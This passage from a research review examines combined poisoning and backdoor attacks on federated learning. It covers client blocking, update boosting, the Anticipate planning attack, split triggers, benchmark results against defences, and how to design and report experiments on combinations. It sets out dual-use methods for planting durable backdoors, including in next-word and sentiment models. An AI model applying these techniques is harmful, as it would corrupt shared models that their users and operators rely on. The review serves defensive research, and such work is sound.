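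Severi and colleagues tested this on DBPedia, a set of encyclopedia entries sorted by topic, with 60 clients and encrypted traffic. After 30 rounds, the method had identified 10 of the 15 clients holding data from the target class. Blocking five clients from then on reduced accuracy on that class from 53% to 6%, while blocking five at random left it at 54%. On handwritten digits, where the useful clients were harder to identify, blocking five of 100 clients reduced accuracy only from 80% to 78%.

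The attacker could also control some clients that relabelled their examples of the target class as another class and boosted their updates tenfold. Without clipping, this poisoning did more damage than blocking the same number of clients, even when the attacker knew exactly whom to block. With clipping, neither attack was clearly dominant, and Severi and colleagues give all four results for a digit held by 15 of 100 clients, with unencrypted traffic:

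| | No poisoning | Seven poisoning clients |
|---|---|---|
| No blocking | 80% | 66% |
| Seven clients blocked | 59% | 40% |

Blocking lowered accuracy by 21 points and poisoning by 14, a total of 35, while the joint attack lowered it by 40. Severi and colleagues say poisoning amplifies the attack, and on the additive scale it does, by five points. On the odds scale, the separate effects predict an accuracy of 41% for the joint attack, so the interaction almost disappears. The figures are averages of four runs, and five points could easily be noise.

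The joint attack also used more resources than either of its parts. In a test without clipping, blocking all 15 clients that the method picked out reduced accuracy on the same digit to 2%, compared with 40% when the attacker blocked seven clients and poisoned with seven. The budgets don't match exactly, because blocking a client takes different resources from controlling one, but the attacker might have done better by blocking more clients.

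If updates are unencrypted, an attacker who can read and block them might have an even simpler option, which is to rewrite them. Unless the clients sign their updates, the attacker could turn honest clients into malicious ones this way without compromising their devices. Severi and colleagues include this case to show the maximum damage and do not expect it in practice. Properly authenticated encryption would prevent rewriting, and an attacker would then more naturally choose blocking.

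### Picking useful clients more often

The server can use the same scores to protect a class. In the defence that Severi and colleagues call up-sampling, the server identifies the clients whose rounds most improve accuracy on the class and doubles their chance of selection. This requires the server to have its own sample of that class. When the attacker only blocked clients, up-sampling raised accuracy on one DBPedia class from 17% to 96%, above the 87% with no attack.

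Against blocking and poisoning together, up-sampling worked only when the server also clipped updates. These are the final accuracies on the target class with unencrypted traffic:

| Data | No attack | Both attacks, no defence | Clipping | Up-sampling | Both defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia, class 1 | 87% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 94% |
| Fashion-MNIST, class 0 | 47% | 3% | 38% | 19% | 58% |
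| EMNIST, digit 0 | 80% | 0% | 6% | 3% | 35% |

Clipping only limits the poisoned updates, and up-sampling only compensates for the missing ones by bringing in more useful updates. On DBPedia, the interaction between the two defences is 91 points, which is much stronger evidence of synergy than anything in the attack results. On Fashion-MNIST, it is only four points because clipping already worked fairly well alone.

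Encryption helps the defender because the server can score each client's update separately, while the attacker has to work from the combined model. With encryption and up-sampling, accuracy on the EMNIST digit was 71% under both attacks. Secure aggregation removes this advantage, and accuracy fell to 63%. Up-sampling may also have a weakness that the experiments did not test. It favours clients that send helpful updates, so accomplices like those in the two-phase attack could send such updates until they are favoured, then plant a backdoor.

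### Could blocking help a backdoor?

Severi and colleagues measured accuracy on a whole class and used no trigger, so any benefit to a backdoor has to be inferred. The benefit is most plausible for a semantic backdoor. If the attacker wants green cars classified as birds, updates from honest clients with correctly labelled green cars will counteract the change. Blocking those clients would make green cars rare in the training data, much like the airline photographs in the edge-case attack.

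With an artificial trigger, no honest client has triggered images, so the attacker has no group of clients with such images to block. Blocking honest clients could still reduce how much their updates dilute the malicious ones. If ten clients take part in a round and the attacker blocks four honest ones, the server averages the six updates it receives, and each malicious client's weight rises from 1/10 to 1/6. Multiplying a malicious update by 1.67 would have the same effect without access to the network, although clipping would counter this boosting but not the blocking.

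More recent studies of backdoors often exclude this kind of attacker. Neves assumes that the attacker cannot interfere with other clients and lacks detailed knowledge of their data. Dao and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows nothing about the other clients. These assumptions are reasonable for an attacker who has compromised a few phones, but not for an internet provider or a government that controls part of the network.

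### Planning for other clients' updates

An attacker can prepare for honest clients' updates without changing them. Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, present an attack called Anticipate, in which the malicious client simulates several future rounds before sending its update. It uses its own clean data to imitate the other clients, then adjusts its update so that the backdoor still works after they have trained. Its objective is

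$$\min_{\theta_{\text{mal}}}\; \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\big(D_b, \theta_i(\theta_{\text{mal}})\big) + \mathcal{L}\big(D_c, \theta_i(\theta_{\text{mal}})\big)\right]$$

Here $\theta_{\text{mal}}$ is the model that the malicious client sends, and $\theta_i(\theta_{\text{mal}})$ is the simulated shared model after $i$ rounds. The first loss is computed on the backdoored data $D_b$ and the second on the clean data $D_c$. An ordinary attack would optimise only the model being sent. A3FL also accounts for later changes to the shared model, but it tunes the trigger, while Anticipate keeps the backdoored inputs fixed and tunes the update.

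Anticipate is better described as a stronger single attack than as a combination, because its simulation runs on the attacker's own device and affects neither the shared model nor the other clients until the malicious update arrives. Without the backdoor loss, the client would only be optimising ordinary accuracy.

Wen and colleagues compared it with a standard boosted attack under a limit on update length. Malicious clients took part either in consecutive rounds or in random rounds among the first 500. The random schedule had 100 malicious updates (50 for Reddit) out of about 5,000 in that period. The table gives average success rates after the last malicious update.

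| Task | Consecutive rounds, standard → Anticipate | Random rounds, standard → Anticipate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uneven data | 63.7% → 68.0% | 47.6% → 73.8% |
| CIFAR-10, evenly divided | 71.0% → 77.8% | 59.4% → 80.6% |
| Reddit, next word | 11.3% → 27.8% | 11.0% → 31.3% |
| Sentiment140, tone of tweets | 27.9% → 36.9% | 26.9% → 29.9% |

Both attacks sent the same number of malicious updates, so Anticipate's gain does not come from sending more of them, although it does need more computation. On CIFAR-10, planning helped far more when the attacker took part in random rounds than in consecutive ones, which would make sense if planning mainly helps the backdoor survive long gaps between malicious updates. The sentiment task showed the opposite, with a gain of nine points in consecutive rounds and three in random ones.

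The malicious client needs only the training settings, which the server gives every participant, and some data resembling other clients' data. On CIFAR-10, 100 images were enough for a useful simulation, but random noise was not. With more than 20 clients per round, 100 malicious updates were no longer enough for the attack to work well.

Wen and colleagues also combined Anticipate with Neurotoxin. The backdoor took much longer to plant, and its final success rate was close to that of Anticipate alone. Both methods try to avoid changes that honest clients will overwrite, so Neurotoxin may have little left to improve, and it leaves Anticipate fewer weights to change. Krum, Multi-Krum and the median rule were effective against Anticipate but noticeably reduced ordinary accuracy. The trimmed mean did not keep the backdoor out but made it fade sooner.

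The 2025 evidence on planning ahead is indirect. Dao and colleagues found that A3FL's published code allowed triggered images to take values that real inputs cannot have, and that the attack became significantly weaker when they corrected this. This weakens the earlier evidence for planning ahead through the trigger, but it does not undermine Anticipate, because the error concerns A3FL's triggers.

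## Why combinations are seldom tested in one study

Published attacks often combine techniques, but few experiments compare using each technique alone, using both together, and using neither. Lian and colleagues give the best count of what is missing, in a review that covers one kind of combination, a backdoor that several malicious clients plant together.

### An audit of distributed backdoors

Lian and colleagues searched three databases for phrases such as "distributed backdoor" and "split trigger", followed citations to find more, and coded 19 attack studies. None compared a split trigger with a whole trigger planted by the same attackers. Only seven reported what happened to the backdoor once only benign clients were training, and none of those compared its attack under a matched schedule with Neurotoxin, Chameleon or IBA, the durable attacks that a single client can carry out. Similarly,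 studies of several backdoors with different targets rarely measure interference against one backdoor planted by the same clients.

Later work has the same problem. Lian and colleagues also examined 15 papers from 2021 to 2025 that use the split-trigger attack DBA as a baseline, 11 on defences and four on attacks. Four papers do not report how many clients run DBA, and eight do not say whether the server samples those clients or the experimenter places them in the rounds. Only one states whether the clients scale their updates. One paper deliberately ran a whole-trigger attack with the same number of attackers, and three others happened to include one, but none presented it as a comparison with DBA. None tested whether a single piece of the trigger still worked after the defence.

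The 15 papers are a chosen sample, so these counts do not give rates for the whole field. The search terms also favoured attacks by groups of clients, so the audit provides no direct evidence about backdoors combined with untargeted or preparatory attacks. The large benchmarks are a better guide to those combinations because they test many attacks in one experimental setting.

### What the benchmarks combine

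In *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 attacks against 17 defences, using two datasets, two training algorithms and two ways of dividing the data. This makes 15 × 17 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2,040 settings, each with only one of the listed attacks, so the benchmark apparently never ran an untargeted attack alongside a backdoor. The software probably doesn't prevent such combinations, because it defines an attack by which stages of a client's work it alters, and one attack can alter several.

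The benchmark does include attacks that combine channels. Eight of the 15 are untargeted attacks on the update, two poison only data, and five are "hybrids" that poison data and also manipulate training or the update. These are the average ASRs of the backdoor attacks across all the server rules:

| Attack | Manipulates training or updates? | ASR, MNIST | ASR, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (fixed trigger) | No | 73.3% | 74.2% |
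| DBA, with boosting | Yes | 39.6% | 63.3% |
| Model replacement, with a stealth term | Yes | 58.4% | 57.3% |
| Edge-case attack | Yes | 59.7% | 40.5% |
| Neurotoxin | Yes | 52.2% | 25.5% |
| Alternating minimisation (boosting with a stealth term) | Yes | 43.0% | 5.1% |

The plain backdoor beat all five hybrids on both datasets. Zhang and colleagues think that model replacement, alternating minimisation and Neurotoxin did worse because they have many settings to tune for each dataset and algorithm. They group DBA and the edge-case attack with BadNets as the strongest attacks because all three need little tuning. Every client also took part in every round, so the plain backdoor did not have to survive long gaps between malicious updates, when some of the hybrids should help most. The table shows that an attack using both channels can do worse than a plain backdoor, but it does not show that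 manipulating updates weakens a backdoor, because the attacks also differ in their triggers.

*BackFed*, the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, covers only backdoors, but it treats the trigger and the update method as separate choices. An experimenter can therefore pair a fixed trigger with ordinary training, Neurotoxin or model replacement. When Dao and colleagues changed how the attacker delivered a fixed trigger on CIFAR-10, Krum lost its place as the best defence, while FoolsGold remained the weakest:

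| Server's rule | ASR, unscaled updates over many rounds | ASR, scaled updates in one round |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 58.2% | 99.4% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 100.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% |
| Clipping | 48.9% | 0.0% |

The scaled malicious updates were far from the honest ones but close to one another, and Dao and colleagues say this is why Krum selected them. Scaling made the attack easier for the trimmed mean to stop because it produced extreme values. The two schedules also differ in the timing and number of updates, but the reversal is still large enough to matter. A paper that tests a combination against only one of these rules could reach opposite conclusions depending on which rule it uses.

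The re-tests also found that Neurotoxin and Chameleon made backdoors last longer when all the malicious clients trained on the same data, as in the original experiments, but were less effective when each client had its own. Earlier papers had overlooked this condition. With different data, Neurotoxin's clients choose different weights to avoid, so their combined update covers more of the model, including weights that honest clients change. Dao and colleagues also found that DBA was weaker than a whole trigger under random sampling. With no defence, its ASR was 37.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 58.2% for the whole trigger, and 0.2% on handwritten characters (FEMNIST), compared with 65.2%.

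### Two goals with different success measures

Untargeted attacks and backdoors have almost opposite measures of success, and this difference is well documented. Zhang and colleagues judge untargeted attacks by how far accuracy falls, and backdoors by ASR together with how well accuracy holds up. For the second group they define a single score:

$$\mathrm{TAI} = \frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{accuracy without attack}} + \mathrm{ASR}$$

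A backdoor with an ASR of 80% and no loss of accuracy scores 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. If the attacker adds an untargeted attack that halves accuracy and leaves the ASR unchanged, the score falls to 1.3, even though both attacks succeeded. Researchers who study the pair have to report two outcomes and decide how much each is worth to the attacker. We can reasonably infer that this discourages such studies, but the benchmark does not establish it.

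The two groups of attacks were also designed for different training algorithms. Seven of the eight untargeted attacks in the benchmark were designed for FedSGD, in which a client takes one training step and sends the result. All five hybrids were designed for FedOpt, in which clients take many steps between updates, as in FedAvg. The algorithm greatly affects how well some attacks work. On evenly divided MNIST data, Neurotoxin's average ASR was 15.2% under FedSGD and 74.6% under FedOpt. The Fang attack, which is untargeted and tries to get past Krum, reduced accuracy on unevenly divided CIFAR-10 data to 29.1% under FedSGD but only to 54.8% under FedOpt. Anyone who tests both kinds of attack in one experiment must pick one algorithm, which is likely to make one kind less effective.

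Untargeted and backdoor attacks also tend to assume different levels of access. Six of the eight untargeted attacks use information from other clients, and several, including inner product manipulation, need the honest clients' updates. In most backdoor papers, the attacker has much less access, and in *BackFed* the attacker knows nothing about the other clients or the server's combining rule. A combined experiment could give every malicious client the greater access, but the backdoor clients could then also use it, perhaps to hide their updates better. The baseline would therefore need to be a backdoor attack that makes full use of the same information.

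### Defences built for one kind of attack

Zhang and colleagues report that researchers often test defences against untargeted attacks separately from defences against backdoors. Their benchmark crosses the two groups. These are average results on MNIST:

| Server's rule | Originally aimed at | Accuracy under untargeted attacks | ASR of targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | – | 62.4% | 76.7% |
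| Krum | Untargeted attacks | 58.4% | 29.1% |
| Bulyan | Untargeted attacks | 56.4% | 27.8% |
| FLTrust | Untargeted attacks | 92.0% | 18.8% |
| Clipping | Backdoors | 77.9% | 75.6% |
| FLAME | Backdoors | 76.6% | 22.2% |

A defence's original purpose is a poor predictor of which attacks it will stop. Krum and Bulyan did worse than plain averaging against the untargeted attacks they were built for, yet they cut the success of targeted attacks by more than half. Clipping showed the opposite pattern, so a server that chose it from the accuracy results alone would be exposed to a backdoor. A server that chose Krum from the targeted-attack results alone would be exposed if the attacker also had some clients attack accuracy. The two sets of results come from separate runs, so they don't show how well a defence works when both attacks arrive in the same round.

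FLTrust did best in both columns, but it needs clean data at the server. Dao and colleagues excluded that assumption from their threat model because it conflicts with the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide.

### Incentives, ceilings and incompatible settings

A paper that introduces an attack usually has to show that it beats earlier ones, and comparing the finished attack with older attacks does this directly. Testing each component with a matched budget can only show that part of the gain came from something else, as it did when Lian and colleagues separated DBA's extra clients from its split trigger. It is a plausible inference that the first comparison helps a paper get published more than the second does. Lian and colleagues give a more charitable explanation, which is that most of the papers followed the evaluation practice of their time.

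When one attack already succeeds nearly 100% of the time, a second technique has almost no room to show a benefit, which removes another reason to test combinations. In *BackFed*'s CIFAR-10 tests, IBA averaged an ASR of 100.0% over the last 30 rounds of the attack, both with no defence and against 12 of 13 defences. Persistence was also near the maximum the experiment could measure. Against most of the aggregation rules, the ASR stayed above 50% for 299 of the 300 rounds tracked after the attack.

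IBA's learned trigger reached an attack success rate (ASR) of up to 60% before any malicious client had poisoned the model, so part of its success did not come from poisoning. FEMNIST would be a more useful dataset for testing synergy, because A3FL, the other learned-trigger attack, reached an ASR of only 60.1% on it without a defence, leaving about 40 points for improvement.

Could readers assemble the missing arms from separate papers? Dao and colleagues' survey of experimental settings suggests not:

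- Papers divide data among clients with different degrees of unevenness, and some weight clients by the size of their datasets while others weight them equally.
- In some experiments the attacker joins one round, in others every tenth round or every round of a set period.
- Neurotoxin's experiments used the same data for training the backdoor and testing it, and measured one source class instead of all the others.
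- Most published code adds the trigger after normalising the image, although a real attacker would have to add it before.
- The code for 3DFed, an attack designed to evade several defences, miscalculated the distances used by the defence DeepSight, which made that defence look weaker than it is.

Attack success rates from two different papers may differ by more than the effect of any interaction between the techniques. A study of the interaction therefore has to run all four arms (no attack, the backdoor alone, the other technique alone, and both together) with the same code.

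### What a full test would cost

Suppose an experimenter wants to test a backdoor together with boosted updates, a learned trigger and an untargeted attack. Each can be on or off, which gives 2⁴ = 16 arms. With five defences, three datasets and five random seeds, the study needs

$$16 \times 5 \times 3 \times 5 = 1{,}200 \text{ runs}$$

Each run may involve hundreds of rounds in which many simulated clients train. Dao and colleagues list slow, one-client-at-a-time simulation among the limitations of earlier frameworks, and report that training clients in parallel made their framework more than seven times faster than Zhang and colleagues' software with 100 clients per round. Computing time is a documented obstacle to large experiments in general, but it cannot fully explain the missing experimental conditions, since Lian and colleagues completed more than 850 runs and Zhang and colleagues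 covered 2,040 settings. Testing a single pair of techniques on one dataset with one defence and five seeds needs only 20 runs.

The experimenter can also leave out some of the 16 arms, usually with a fractional factorial design, which runs a balanced selection of them. A half-size version here would keep the arms with an even number of techniques switched on: none, each of the six pairs, and all four. Each technique is then on in four arms and off in four, so the experimenter can still measure its average effect.

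The half-size design needs fewer arms, but it cannot separate some interactions between techniques. To measure the interaction between the backdoor and boosting, the experimenter compares the arms where both are on or both are off with the arms where only one is on. In the half-size design, the same comparison also measures the interaction between the learned trigger and the untargeted attack, so if the two groups differ, the experimenter cannot tell which pair is responsible. Boosting and stealth also matter only when there is a backdoor to strengthen. Effects that depend on three techniques at once are therefore quite likely, and the half-size design mixes them into the estimates for single techniques.

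For this subject it may be better to choose the arms by hand:

| Design | Arms | Runs | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 16 | 1,200 | Cost |
| None, each technique alone, every pair | 11 | 825 | Misses effects that need three or four techniques |
| Half-size fractional design | 8 | 600 | Cannot tell some pairs apart |
| None, each technique alone, the backdoor with each partner | 8 | 600 | Does not test the partners with one another |

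The last design directly gives the interaction term for each pairing with the backdoor. It needs at least one more arm, which adds 75 runs, because the untargeted attack uses its own clients. For a fair comparison, those clients would plant the backdoor instead.

Working in two stages would reduce the number of runs further. Screening the eight arms on one dataset takes 8 × 5 × 5 = 200 runs. The experimenter could then test the most promising pair on the other two datasets, using its four arms and a matched control, which takes another 5 × 5 × 2 × 5 = 250 runs. The total is 450, and the second stage tests whether the pair did well in the first by luck. Cutting the number of seeds would be a worse way to reduce runs, because the interaction term is already noisier than the four ASRs used to calculate it.

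### Whether rare combinations matter in practice

Perhaps researchers are right to ignore elaborate combinations because even simple attacks fail in real systems. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) make the strongest case for this in *Back to the Drawing Board*. They point out that leading attack papers assume the attacker controls up to 25% of the clients. For a keyboard app with about a billion installations, that would be 250 million phones.

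They also sort possible attackers by aim, knowledge and ability, and argue that only two kinds are realistic in production. One poisons data in advance without access to the model. The other controls the training software on some devices, sees the model and adapts its updates as training goes on. With many phones as clients, plain averaging and no defence, the two kinds of attack reduced accuracy as follows:

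| Dataset | No attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% of clients | Manipulated updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

With a robust combining rule, even attacks by 1% of clients reduced accuracy by less than one point in most settings, and a simple limit on update length protected the model as well as more complicated rules. When the clients were organisations, poisoned data had no effect even under plain averaging. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider manipulated updates unlikely in that setting, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software.

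The argument is a good reason to distrust experiments in which a fifth of the clients are malicious. But losses of nine and ten points from one client in 10,000 seem large for a system that they call highly robust, and plain averaging was the only rule in production use that they knew of. More importantly, they tested only untargeted attacks. A backdoor only needs to change the model's response to a few inputs, not degrade its overall performance. Neves planted effective backdoors with one malicious client in 1,000, although Sun and colleagues' attack weakened at shares below 1%. Realistic numbers of attackers make backdoors harder to plant but don't rule them out.

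Combinations may still matter even when a simple limit on update length succeeds, because projection, Neurotoxin, learned triggers and coordinated updates all aim to plant or preserve a backdoor with updates of ordinary size. Whether a simple defence is enough depends on whether any of these techniques work together at realistic scale, which an experiment with one untargeted attack cannot show.

The production argument is more useful for choosing which combinations to test. By that argument, attacks that need all their clients in the same round are low priority, as are attackers who can read every honest update. A natural pairing also follows from the two realistic attackers, because someone might influence the data on many phones but control the software on only a few. The poisoned data could maintain a weak backdoor between rounds while the controlled phones strengthened it. Shejwalkar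 and colleagues report figures for the two kinds of access separately, and for a backdoor the joint effect could be larger or smaller than the sum.

### A reporting checklist for combinations

Lian and colleagues end their review with a checklist for attacks by several clients. It adapts easily to other combinations:

| What the checklist asks for | What to report for a combination |
|---|---|
| Number of attackers and their actual participation in each round | The same figures for each technique, especially when different clients carry them out |
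| Poisoning budget and how the arms match | Clients, updates, poisoned images, weight in the average and trigger pixels in every arm |
| A whole-trigger baseline with the same attackers | Each technique alone, and the same clients all using the stronger technique |
| Trigger layout and length of local training | The settings of every arm, with an equal effort to tune each one |
| ASR of pieces and subsets | ASR with each technique removed, and with each trigger separately if there are several |
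| ASR after a benign-only period | Persistence in all four arms after the same number of benign rounds |
| Clean accuracy at every reported time | Accuracy at the round where ASR is measured, which exposes a model that gives every input the target label |
| Malicious updates that the defence accepted | Acceptance rates for each kind of malicious update, so that a decoy effect would be visible |
| Pieces that still work after a defence | Each backdoor's ASR after filtering or repair |

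Lian and colleagues also recommend using strong single-client attacks as baselines and reporting results for each seed. Results for each seed matter because a split-trigger attack can work almost perfectly in some runs and fail in others. If an attack reaches 95% in three runs and 5% in two, its average is 59%, which is far from the result of any run. Adding a technique that brought the two failed runs up to 95% would raise the average by 36 points, even though it made the attack more reliable without strengthening the backdoors that already worked.

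The checklist should also include an arm with no poisoning. Split-trigger studies can usually omit it because a fixed patch has little effect on a clean model, but IBA's learned trigger has a 60% success rate on a clean model, so omitting the arm there would be misleading. Researchers should also report the success rates of all four arms, not only the gain from the combination, so that readers can calculate the interaction additively, assuming independence, or on the odds scale.
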